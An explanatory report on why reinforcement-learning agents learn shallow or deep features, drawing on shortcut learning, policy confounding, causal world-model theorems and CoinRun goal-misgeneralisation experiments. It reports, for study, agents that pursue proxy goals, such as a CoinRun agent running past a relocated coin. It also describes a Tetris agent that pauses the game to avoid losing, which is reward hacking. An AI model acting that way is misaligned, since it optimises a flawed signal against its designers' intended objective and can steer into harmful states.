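# Shallow and deep features in reinforcement learning: how rewards and constraints affect robustness to new conditions

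## What shallow and deep features are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train game players, robots and language models. These agents often perform well under their training conditions but fail after a modest change, such as a different wall colour or object position. A common explanation is that some agents respond to what determines the outcome, informally called deep features, while others respond to cues that only accompanied the outcome in training, called shallow features. Researchers do not yet know how far the reward and any constraints designers place on the agent determine which kind it learns, or whether knowing an agent's features makes it possible to predict its failures.

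### The charger beside the red door

Suppose a small robot has to find its charger and dock. It trains in simulated rooms that differ in size and furniture, but the charger is always beside a red door. At each step the robot is in some state, which covers everything that affects what can happen next, including the robot's position, the furniture, the door and the charger. It takes an action, such as moving forward or sideways. Its policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action, the robot receives a reward of +10 if it has docked and −1 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return J(π), which averages over rooms and chance.

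Together these pieces make up a Markov decision process. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) write it as a tuple (S, A, R, T, p) of the states, the actions, the reward function, the transition function T(s′|s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, and the distribution p of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Longer tasks usually need a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, so that J(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ]. The robot's episodes are short enough to leave γ at 1. A robot with a camera sees only part of the state, so its policy must rely on observations, perhaps with a memory of earlier ones. The policy's state representation is the part of this information that it retains.

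Suppose one policy steers to the charger, and another steers to the red door and docks because the charger is there. If the charger is four steps away, both earn −1 −1 −1 +10 = 7. They also tie in every other training room, so J(π) is the same for both, and further training in those rooms gives no reward-based reason to prefer either. Kirk and colleagues similarly point out that if two factors always vary together in a training set, an agent cannot learn from it that they can vary independently.

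Then someone moves the charger to the opposite wall, again four steps from the robot, and ends each episode after 20 steps. The charger-seeking policy still earns 7. The door-seeking policy crosses the room to the red door, waits there, and earns −20. A policy's regret is the best achievable return minus the return the policy obtains. The door-seeking policy's regret was 0 throughout training and is now 27.

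### Features, and the changes that expose them

A feature is something a trained network computes from its input and uses to choose actions. Information that the network computes but doesn't use is not a feature in this sense. For example, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity) may recover information about a red door even though the policy chooses actions based on something else.

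A shallow feature supports good actions in training but stops doing so under a stated change of conditions. A deep feature tracks what determines outcomes in the environment and still supports good actions after the change. "Deep" here does not refer to the number of layers in the network. A shortcut is a rule for acting that relies on shallow features.

Whether a feature is shallow or deep depends on the stated change. A red-door detector is shallow if the change is moving the charger, but it still works if someone only rearranges the furniture. Similarly, a robot might recognise the charger by its green light. The light moves with the charger, so the feature still works after the charger moves and counts as deep for that change. If the change is that the bulb burns out, the same feature is shallow. Kirk and colleagues argue similarly that improving generalisation is an underspecified goal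 until someone says which changes are in view, because a gain in some settings could be a loss in others. For example, in a building where furniture hides the chargers and every charger is beside a red door, a robot that ignores doors would do worse than one that looks for red doors.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) ran a toy experiment with the same structure in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small, fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures that followed this arrangement but fell to random guessing on pictures that did not, because it had learned to classify by location. At least two other rules would have fitted the training pictures, one based on shape and one on the number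 of white pixels (the moons were smaller).

Geirhos and colleagues sort such rules by which data they work on. Most conceivable rules fail even on the training data. Some fit the training examples but fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both and fails only on examples from a different source, where the intended rule still works. A conventional held-out test therefore cannot catch a shortcut. For example, the door-seeking robot would get a perfect score on a held-out test of a thousand new rooms if the charger were beside a red door in every one.

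Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut in the star-and-moon experiment, because it applies the same filters all over the picture. It would have learned a different feature from the same pictures and labels. The researchers name four influences on what a network learns: its architecture, its training data, the training objective and the optimisation procedure. In reinforcement learning, rewards and constraints are part of the objective. They also affect the data, because they influence the agent's actions, which affect what it sees next. To attribute a difference in features to the reward, an experiment has to keep the architecture and optimiser fixed.

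The same paper draws a parallel with educational research, where "surface learning" means learning by rote and "deep" learning carries over to new problems. Multiple-choice exams can reward rote learning, while essay questions discourage it. Much of the interest in redesigning rewards rests on a similar hope, that changing the reward will change what kind of learning takes place. In the paper's example from agent training, however, a program learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose, exploiting a flaw in the reward during training itself. The robot's reward has no such flaw, since it is given only for docking, and the problem lies in the choice of rooms.

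### Neighbouring terms and the lack of a measure

A spurious correlation is a property of the training conditions. In the example, the red door and the charger appeared together in training, although the door does not charge anything. This correlation exists whether or not any agent relies on it, whereas a shallow feature belongs to a particular trained network. "Proxy" most often refers to a goal, as when "reach the red door" is a proxy for "reach the charger".

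Causal features come closest to deep ones. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment that splits the state into a core part and a spurious part, s = [s_core, s_spurious]. The spurious part helps predict the best action in training but becomes noise at test. Giving the policy only the four core variables, without the eight spurious ones, works well, but the experimenters have to know which variables are which. The green light on the charger shows that causal and deep features can differ, since a feature can track the cause of success without responding to the cause itself.

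No standard measure places a feature on a scale from shallow to deep. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) notes that the literature also has no canonical definition for the related distinction between features that are easy and difficult to learn. Researchers can, however, measure reliance on a particular cue that they already suspect. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a study of language-model agents that call tools, adapts one such measure from earlier work on classifiers. It writes each input as x = (x_c, a), where x_c stands for the causal features and a for the spurious cue, and groups the cases by correct answer and cue. The measure is the error rate in the worst group minus the average error rate.

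Suppose the robot's charger stood away from the red door in 2 of every 100 rooms. The door-seeking policy fails in exactly those rooms, so its average failure rate is 2%, its failure rate in the worst group is 100%, and the gap is 98 percentage points. The gap helps detect reliance on a cue only if somebody thought to list that cue. A large gap can also arise because the rare rooms are harder for some unrelated reason.

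### Constraints on the agent

Designers often want the robot to do more than reach its charger. They may want it not to hit things on the way. Let each collision cost 1, and let J_C(π) be the expected total cost of a policy. The constrained problem is then

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the largest expected cost that the designers will accept. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, use this formulation, the constrained Markov decision process, which is the usual one in research on safe reinforcement learning. A common way to attack it is to fold the cost into the objective and maximise

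J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where λ, the penalty weight, is zero or more. A smaller d or a larger λ means a stronger constraint.

The two are not interchangeable. Suppose the limit d is 0.5 and the robot can take a fast route with a return of 7 and one collision on average, which breaks the limit, or a careful route with a return of 5 and 0.1 collisions. In the penalised form, the fast route scores 7 − 0.5λ and the careful one 5 + 0.4λ, so the careful route scores higher once λ exceeds about 2.2. Tightening d while λ stays fixed doesn't change which policy is best, because λd adds the same amount to both scores.

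The limit d matters in methods that adjust λ during training. After each round, these methods add a multiple of J_C(π) − d to λ, without letting it fall below zero, so λ rises when the robot collides more often than the limit allows and falls when it collides less often. According to Belouadah and colleagues, a badly tuned fixed penalty leaves the policy either overcautious or persistently violating the constraint, while an adjustable penalty reacts late, so the policy swings between the two. Two experiments on "constraint strength" may therefore have changed different things. A limit can also be too loose to matter. For example, lowering d from 5 to 2 has no effect on a robot whose fastest route involves one collision.

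A behavioural constraint limits the costs or violations that a policy may incur, such as collisions. A resource limit restricts or penalises the agent's use of speed, energy or information. The two can have the same mathematical form, since a designer can treat battery use as a cost and cap it, but they may affect what the agent learns differently. A collision penalty gives the robot a reason to track furniture without changing how useful the door cue is. A blurry camera might hide the charger's small green light but not the big red door, which would push the robot towards the shallow feature. Other resource limits may help. In *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019), where an agent learns to evade a predator, the experiments suggest that slower agents learn more useful features.

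### Kinds of novel condition

A novel condition is a situation that training did not cover. Four kinds come up repeatedly, and a robot that copes with one can fail under another.

| Kind of change | What differs from training | Example | The door-seeking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | What the agent observes | Someone paints the door blue | Loses its cue, though the charger has not moved |
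| Dynamics | What the actions do | The floor becomes slippery | Skids, but still heads the right way |
| Layout | Where things are at the start | The charger moves to the opposite wall | Drives to the door and waits |
| Trajectory | Which states the agent passes through, in the same environment | Someone sets the robot down in a corner it never visits | Copes, if it can see the door |

The last column would be different for a robot that had memorised a sequence of turns. It would still work with new paint but would fail at the unfamiliar corner.

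Repainting the door is an example of what Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, calls a nuisance novelty, a change that leaves the optimal solution the same. (His "shortcut novelty" is a change that opens up a shorter route, and is unrelated to shortcuts in the sense used here.) *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) gives gravity and friction as examples of dynamics that can change, and keeps the reward function fixed. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates such cases from "task generalisation", in which only the reward function changes. Whether moving the charger changes the reward function depends on how the designers wrote it. If it rewards docking wherever the charger is, the move changes only the starting state, but if it is written in terms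 of fixed coordinates, the move changes the reward function.

Changes of trajectory are the easiest to overlook because they can happen without any change in the environment. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) focus on these changes in *Bad Habits*. Their experiments alter the dynamics, but only to force agents onto paths that were already possible. They trace the resulting failures to correlations that an agent's own settled behaviour creates, which they call policy confounding.

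Researchers have studied some of the four kinds more than others. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting state and 29 vary the observations, while 19 vary the dynamics and only one of those varies nothing else. This is partly because rearranging or recolouring objects takes less programming than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

### Losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal

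After the charger has moved, the robot might spin on the spot and bump into the wall until time runs out, or it might weave between the chairs, stop at the red door and stay there. The return is −20 either way, but the robot that spins has lost its competence, while the one that reaches the door still navigates well and goes to the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first empirical demonstrations of this second kind of failure, including an agent in the video game CoinRun that runs past a relocated coin to the end of the level.

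One definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two explanations of the agent's path. The first is that the agent is maximising some reward function, and the second is that the path comes from an arbitrary policy with no goal. The agent has misgeneralised its goal when the test reward is low and the first explanation makes the observed paths more probable on average than the second does. The training reward R is then the intended objective, and the reward R′ that the agent appears to maximise is its behavioural objective. Behaviour alone may not identify R′, since several objectives can fit the same behaviour. For example, a robot parked at the red door may be seeking doors, red things, or that particular wall.

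Langosco and colleagues also give two necessary conditions for this failure. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills rather than memorise action sequences, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective during training but not afterwards. They note that neither condition is demanding, and that meeting both does not guarantee that the agent learns the proxy. They worry more about this failure than about incompetence because a capable agent with the wrong goal can steer itself into arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent can only cause harm by accident.

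Shallow features can cause either failure. The red-door detector sends the robot straight to the wrong place, while a memorised sequence of turns may leave it stuck behind a sofa. A low score in a changed environment is not enough to tell which of these happened.

### Three links to test

The claim that rewards and constraints affect robustness through features raises three separate questions. The first is whether changing the training conditions, such as by using a different reward or a tighter limit, changes the features the network computes and uses. The second is whether agents that rely on the door cue fail when the charger moves, and whether the others succeed. The third is whether training conditions affect failure, regardless of what happens inside the network.

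An experiment can establish the direct link between training and behaviour without showing anything about features. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, using 190 different training histories, and then recorded which of two objects each agent went to in 276 new pairings. Their model predicts those choices from the training history alone by simulating a few latent variables, which represent how strongly the agent favours, for example, crosses or the colour red. Brown and Young fitted these variables to behaviour and did not read them out of the networks, so accurate predictions don't show what the networks compute.

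A better outcome after a change in training does not show that better features caused it. If the robot's speed is capped during training, it may find the moved charger more often because it learned to recognise chargers, or only because it learned to wander more and bumps into the charger by luck. Conversely, a collision penalty might make the charger's position easier for a probe to read from the network's activity while the policy still steers by the door. Even solid evidence that a penalty produces charger-tracking features, and that such features help when the charger moves, would not show that the penalty itself helps when the charger moves, because it might also make the robot too cautious to leave its starting corner.

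The feature most visibly associated with failure may not be the one that causes it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports an example with a real robot that learned from demonstrations rather than reward. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top of it. In the training data, each motion appeared more often with a particular background colour. During testing, the background was always white, the colour associated with horizontal pulling. A method that trained classifiers to tell failed states from successful ones appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, but the cause was the white background. A different method traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of a white background, and after the researchers rebalanced the data, the robot succeeded 84% of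 the time. Comparing failed and successful runs could not separate the effect of the book from that of the background, but changing the background while keeping the books the same can.

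## Mathematical results on what a policy must represent

The door-seeking robot failed because of how its training rooms were arranged. In policy confounding, the misleading correlation comes from the agent's own routine, because things that vary independently in the environment may always occur together along its usual path. Suau and colleagues derived what information such an agent can do without. Their result concerns the link from training conditions to features. Two other sets of theorems concern the link between features and failure. They assume an agent that doesn't fail and derive what its behaviour must encode.

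### Representations that are good enough for familiar paths

Treat a state s as a list of variables, such as the agent's current location and the things it has seen so far. A state representation Φ keeps some of these variables and discards the rest. It is Markov if the variables it keeps are enough to predict the immediate reward and the next representation, in every state and for every action:

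R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)

P(Φ(s′) | s, a) = P(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

An agent with such a representation can do as well as one that keeps every variable. But an agent following a policy π visits only some of the states and takes only some of the actions available in them. Suau and colleagues call a representation π-Markov if the two equations hold for those states and actions, even if they fail for others.

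This weaker requirement can take fewer variables, because a variable matters only if it separates situations that the agent meets. In the extreme case, if the policy never moves the agent, the representation needs no variables, because the agent always gets the same reward in the same place. Suau and colleagues prove that the variables in any minimal Markov representation include a π-Markov subset, which is sometimes smaller than the full set.

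A representation tied to one policy can also include variables that have no real bearing on the task. In one of the paper's examples, an agent crosses a grid from a fixed starting cell and always takes the same steps. Its position then follows from the time, so it could choose every action from the time alone. After one unexpected delay, such an agent's actions would no longer match its position.

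### The Frozen T-Maze

The main example is a small grid world called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only in its starting cell, then travels to the far end of the maze, where there is a green goal and a purple goal. Reaching the goal that matches the signal earns +1, and reaching the other earns −1. Every step adds a reward of −0.1. The agent can always see its location. Its network receives a stack of past observations, so the agent can remember the signal.

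The minimal Markov representation has two variables, the initial signal and the current location. If the agent learns to take an upper path after a green signal and a lower path after a purple one, and the two paths share no cell after the start, its location reveals which signal it saw. From the first step onwards, location alone is then a π-Markov representation, and the agent can forget the signal without losing any reward.

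Two different policies can follow these paths. One remembers the signal and goes to the matching goal. The other uses only its location, continuing to the green goal from the upper path and to the purple goal from the lower one. If each route takes eight steps, both policies earn 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 in every training episode.

The test version keeps the same goals and signal but adds a patch of ice in the middle of the maze, which slides the agent between the upper and lower paths. If the signal was green and the ice has put the agent on the lower path, the policy that remembers the signal crosses back. Its return is 0 if that takes two extra steps. The policy that uses only location continues to the purple goal, for a return of −1 − 0.8 = −1.8.

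Suau and colleagues define policy confounding through the difference between observing a situation and bringing it about. Under the learned policy, an agent at the green goal always receives +1, because it only goes there after a green signal. If somebody places the agent there regardless of the signal, the reward may be +1 or −1. They prove that such a mismatch exists whenever a π-Markov representation uses only part of a minimal Markov one. In this report's terms, location as a stand-in for the signal is a shallow feature with respect to the agent being pushed off the path, and the remembered signal is a deep one.

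### How the step penalty contributes

Without the step penalty or discounting, an agent that wandered around the maze but remembered the signal would earn +1 for reaching the right goal, as much as one that went straight there. With the penalty, a two-step detour lowers the return by 0.2, so training favours direct routes. On direct routes, the agent's location can be enough to identify the signal, whereas a wandering agent's location is a poor guide because it could be in almost any cell after either signal.

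If the agent ends up on the other colour's path in a fraction e of its episodes, a policy that uses only location gets −1 instead of +1 in those episodes. Forgetting the signal therefore lowers the average return per episode by about 2e, ignoring step penalties. If the agent strays in 10% of episodes, the loss is about 0.2. As the agent gets better at avoiding wasted steps, e falls towards zero, and so does the extra reward from keeping the deep feature.

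Suau and colleagues note that the two separate paths are not the only optimal ones. An agent whose routes for green and purple overlapped would earn just as much, but it would still need the signal where they overlapped. The penalty therefore narrows the choice to routes on which location can, but need not, replace the signal, and something else in training determines which one the agent learns. The experiments kept the penalty fixed, so this account of its effect is based on the structure of the task, not on a measured comparison.

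### What the trained agents did

Suau and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and a deep Q-network (DQN). PPO is on-policy, meaning it updates the policy using only episodes from the current policy. DQN is off-policy and learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that includes episodes from earlier policies.

The experiments used the Frozen T-Maze and two other grid worlds. In Key2Door, the agent picks up a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other, but it can't see whether it is holding the key. At test it starts near the door with no key. In Diversion, the agent can see its full position but normally stays in the top row. In the test version, a sign forces it down to the bottom row. Diversion shows that policy confounding doesn't depend on memory, because the agent ignores something it can currently see.

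Averaged over ten runs, the PPO agents' return in the altered mazes first rose along with their training return, then fell once the agents had committed to a route. The DQN agents stayed optimal in both versions.

A falling score could have other causes, so the researchers also checked what the PPO policy was using. They gave it the same history twice, once with the true signal and once with the colour switched, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps in the Frozen T-Maze, switching the signal strongly changed these probabilities in the top right cell. By 100,000 steps this effect had disappeared, and the signal mattered only at the start. The agents had learned to use the deep feature and then stopped using it.

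The suggested remedies all broaden the agent's experience. A DQN agent with a buffer of 100,000 experiences coped with the ice, while one that kept only the latest 10,000 got worse. Making the small-buffer agent take a random action 10% of the time fixed this. For PPO, replacing 20% of actions with random ones prevented the decline in the Frozen T-Maze but not in Key2Door. However, enough noise can change which policy is best, and exploration can be dangerous outside a simulator. By the same reasoning, a tight behavioural constraint could encourage shallow features by keeping the agent on a few safe paths, although none of these experiments included such a constraint.

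Suau and colleagues built the mazes to expose the effect and make no claim about how common it is in realistic tasks. But they interpret several earlier findings as examples of it, such as Atari agents memorising sequences of actions and game-playing agents responding to the timer or to background clouds.

### The advantage function

PPO's failure turned out to depend on a detail of how it was set up. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make an action more or less likely according to how well it worked. One measure of this is the Q-value, Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Another is the advantage,

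A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the expected return from that state under the current policy. Subtracting V(s) leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy, which is the usual reason for doing it.

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, argues that the subtraction also counteracts policy confounding. If the network estimates V from a representation Φ that lumps several states together, the advantage becomes

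A(s, a) = [1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))] × [Q(s, a) − Q̃].

Here P(s, a | Φ(s)) is how often this state-action pair occurs among all pairs with the same representation, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the others. The first factor shrinks the update for common pairs but barely changes it for rare ones.

The paper's worked example uses a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key. Opening the door with the key earns 1, and reaching it without the key earns 0. Suppose the agent has come to represent only its location and takes the best action 90% of the time. When it reaches the cell beside the door, it has the key on 99.9% of visits. Moving right towards the door has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. Training on Q-values therefore steadily reinforces moving right when the agent has the key, and the rare visits without it have no effect. The corresponding advantages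 are 0.006 and −0.994, so training on advantages has almost no effect when the agent has the key but strongly discourages moving right when it doesn't.

Agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions of all three mazes, whereas agents trained on Q-values did badly in the test versions. This held for PPO and for REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method. Since PPO normally uses advantages, this seems to conflict with the earlier result. Suau suggests that the discrepancy comes from a common extra step that rescales the advantages in each training batch and so removes the weighting. When he tested PPO with this step, the agents again failed in the Key2Door test. Larger batches helped the agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

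It is less clear that the weighting works as the formula suggests. In the Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on Q-values settled on one path per signal, while agents trained on advantages kept using various equally good routes and relied on the signal throughout the maze. They may have kept using the signal because the weighting emphasised rare cases, or because their routes varied and so location could not replace it. The derivation also assumes that Q comes at least partly from the returns of actual episodes. If a network estimated Q entirely from the same reduced representation, the formula would no longer hold.

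Still, the agents learned to rely on different features despite having the same maze and reward, because their algorithms turned that reward into updates differently. A step penalty that encourages a shortcut under one version of PPO may therefore do no harm under another.

### From robust behaviour to a causal model

An agent can be optimal in one maze while remembering very little. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines what an agent must know to do well after a wide range of changes to its environment.

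They describe the environment with a causal model, which consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a utility U, which plays the role of the return. A shift σ is an intervention on the environment, and the agent knows which shift has taken place. Its policy under that shift, π_σ, satisfies a regret bound δ if

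E[U under π_σ] ≥ E[U under the best policy for σ] − δ

for every shift in the family. Knowing the shift makes the agent's task easier, so whatever it needs to know in this case it also needs when it has to work out the shift for itself.

The family of shifts is very large. It includes every "local" intervention, which changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by fixing its value or moving an object two metres to the left. It also includes every mixture, in which one intervention occurs with probability q and another with probability 1 − q, and shifts that hide some of the agent's inputs.

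The theorem needs two main assumptions. The first is that the agent's decision doesn't influence any variable that affects the utility. Guessing a label satisfies this, but driving a robot around a room does not. The second is that no single policy is best for every possible distribution of the variables. If one were, an agent using it would never need to adapt. Richens and Everitt also assume the utility function is known.

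Under these assumptions, a zero-regret agent's policies provably determine the whole causal model of the variables that affect utility, including variables the agent never observes. If the regret is small but above zero, the policies determine an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to δ. The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects only the spread of outcomes and not their average, so the agent's best choice doesn't depend on it.

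### A two-action example

The proof finds the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose the robot must choose between a left room and a right room, without looking, and earns 1 if it picks the room with the charger and 0 otherwise. In every training building, the room with the charger has a red door and the other room doesn't. The charger is on the left in 80% of buildings.

Two histories fit these facts. An electrician may have installed the charger first, and a painter then painted that room's door red. Or the painter may have come first, and the electrician then chose the room because its door was red. Both histories produce the same training data, but repainting the doors before the electrician arrives would change where the charger is installed only in the second.

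Assume the electrician came first, and consider an intervention that makes the left door red whatever else happens. The charger is still on the left with probability 0.8, so going left is better by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Under another intervention, which puts the charger on the right, going right is better by 1. Now mix them, with probability q for the red left door and 1 − q for the moved charger. The expected gain from going left instead of right is

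0.6q − (1 − q) = 1.6q − 1.

This gain is zero at q = 0.625, so an optimal robot goes right when q is below 0.625 and left when it is above. An observer who doesn't know the probability p that the charger is on the left can recover it from this switching point. In general the gain is (2p − 1)q − (1 − q), which is zero when p = 1/(2q), so a switching point of 0.625 gives p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

The observer then repeats the test with an intervention that makes the right door red. The robot again switches at 0.625, so the probability that the charger is on the left is still 0.8. The observer can conclude that the door's color does not affect the charger's position. If the painter had come first, the estimates would have been 1 with the red door on the left and 0 with it on the right.

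If the robot's regret can be as high as 0.1, it can pick either room when the gain is between −0.1 and 0.1, which happens when q is between 0.5625 and 0.6875. The observer then knows only that p is between about 0.73 and 0.89. Richens and Everitt ran a procedure like this on 1,000 randomly generated environments to measure how errors in the recovered model depend on regret.

The example also shows why some training data cannot produce a robust agent. A robot that wrongly believes the charger follows the red door will go right when somebody makes the right door red. It then finds the charger 20% of the time instead of 80%, a regret of 0.6. The robot cannot learn from the training buildings alone whether its belief is correct, and Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to such shifts involves a hidden causal discovery problem. A different reward would help only if it led the robot to gather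 new evidence, or if the designers built the missing information into the reward.

Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy for any of these shifts. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) applies this idea to an agent that sees only part of the state and doesn't know what has changed. The agent maintains beliefs about the state and the shift together.

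The restriction on the agent's influence is a serious limitation for reinforcement learning, which is mostly about actions that change the environment. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such tasks and say that the assumption mainly simplifies the proof. A later paper cited in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* claims in its title that the result holds "even under mediation", meaning in tasks where the agent's decision affects the utility through the environment.

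### Longer goals require a more accurate model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions can change the state of the environment. The goal varies, but the rules of the environment stay fixed. The environment has finitely many states, all observable, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here means an estimate of the transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a).

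A simple goal is to reach a certain state, either immediately or eventually. The agent may also have to meet several sub-goals in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. "Go to the kitchen, then the living room, then the charger" has depth three. Goals can offer alternatives too, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. The theorem applies to an agent whose chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines every transition probability P with an error of at most

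√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Suppose that moving forward on a slippery floor works with probability 0.8. An agent within 10% of the best possible success rate must encode that probability to within about 0.19 for goals of depth 11, and to within 0.06 for goals of depth 101. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 1,001 must also encode it to within 0.06. But if a transition has a probability of 0.001, the error allowed for the first agent at depth 101 is almost five times the probability itself, so an agent may be competent at fairly long tasks and encode next to nothing about a rare accident.

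The proof again relies on a switching point. The agent repeatedly goes to the slippery spot, tries to move forward and comes back. It can satisfy its goal by succeeding either at most r times in a fixed number of attempts or more than r times, and its behaviour shows which it is pursuing. With ten attempts and a success probability of 0.8, the chance of at most seven successes is 32%, and of at most eight, 62%. An optimal agent therefore aims for "more than r" when r is 7 and "at most r" when r is 8. This switch implies that the success probability is between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 attempts and a switch at 80, the range narrows to about 0.794 to 0.804.

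At depth one, the formula divides by zero and gives no useful bound. Richens and colleagues prove separately that no such bound exists for agents whose goals must be met immediately after their first action. Such an agent needs to know only which action is more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3 or 0.2 and 0.1, so an observer cannot infer them from its policy. To pursue longer goals, the agent must compare uncertain courses of action, and for that it needs the probabilities themselves.

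The method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on more data could handle deeper goals, and the models recovered from these agents were more accurate. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, yet the models' average error remained low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover an accurate model in simple environments, though the proof doesn't cover this case.

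Adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can know all the transition probabilities without knowing which of two simultaneous features of a state causes the other. For example, a robot might learn to reach any place in its building and carry out long lists of errands there without knowing whether repainting a door would move the charger.

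### From capable agents back to training

These theorems are compatible with policy confounding. The location-only policy has no regret in the original Frozen T-Maze but large regret on the ice, so it doesn't satisfy a regret bound that covers both. The theorems also imply that if an agent's policy doesn't encode the relevant causal relations, some shift in the family will make it fail, but they don't identify that shift in advance or give the probability of encountering it in use. An agent that encodes a good model may still fail because it plans badly.

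The theorems have much weaker implications for training. They describe what must be true of an agent that already performs well across many shifts or goals, but they don't show that any particular reward, penalty weight or limit produces such an agent. Richens and Everitt write that an incentive to learn a causal model does not mean that training on a simple reward is sufficient to learn one. Training to minimise worst-case regret targets the condition in the theorems more directly, but experiments are needed to determine whether the resulting agent meets it.

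The utility function affects which variables a robust agent has to model. In the two-room example, furniture that the robot cannot see and isn't penalized for hitting has no effect on its utility, so the theorem doesn't require the robot to encode anything about it. If the designers subtract a penalty for collisions, the furniture affects the utility, and an agent with low regret under every shift must encode how likely the furniture is to be in the way. This is a reason to expect constraints to influence features, but it applies only to agents that have become robust. A robot trained with the same penalty might simply learn to avoid the room where it usually collided.

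A recoverable model also doesn't have to exist as a separate part of the network. In the two-room example, the robot could follow a written rule telling it to go left when q is above 0.625. An observer could calculate the probability of 0.8 from that threshold, even though the robot has no stored map and never simulates anything. The recovery methods query the policy many times and establish that its responses contain the information. Richens and colleagues therefore claim only that the policy encodes a world model, and leave open whether the agent uses one to plan. Settling that requires looking inside trained networks, where some researchers have reported signs of planning.

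## Tests that change the environment after training

Researchers can investigate which features an agent relies on without examining its network. They train it until it earns a high reward, stop the training, change one property of the environment, and compare its behaviour with what they would expect if it relied on each candidate feature. Moving the charger is a good test of the robot because a charger detector and a red-door detector would send it to different places. Rearranging the furniture would be a poor test because the robot would dock with either detector.

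These tests measure directly how training conditions affect failure, but they give only indirect evidence about features.

### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues applied this method in 2022 to CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives the only reward, which is 10, and ends the episode. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. For training, the researchers always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, then moved the coin to a random reachable place.

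The agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. As with the charger beside the red door, the training reward could not have prevented this. In the original levels, heading for the coin and heading for the end produce the same path and the same reward of 10, so training on more levels of the same kind would not have helped. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent in this position to learn whichever goal is easier, and moving right doesn't require recognising any object.

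An agent that runs to the right hits many coins by accident, so its test scores are hard to interpret. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 altered levels. A script that cycled through three rightward moves, without any input from the screen, got it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from having partly learned to seek the coin.

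A better control keeps the agent the same and hides the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues did this with their own CoinRun agents in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that the average reward was nearly identical whether or not the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin less often than this baseline predicted, so they may have responded to it a little.

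### How much variety the training needs

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels reduced it further.

By a rough calculation, the difference in reward was small. The script used by Armstrong and colleagues missed 44.5% of randomly placed coins. If 2% of levels have such a coin, a policy that only runs right loses about 0.02 × 0.445 × 10 ≈ 0.09 points per level, out of a possible 10, which would be barely noticeable in the average training reward. Without the moved coins, the policy loses no reward, so training does not correct it.

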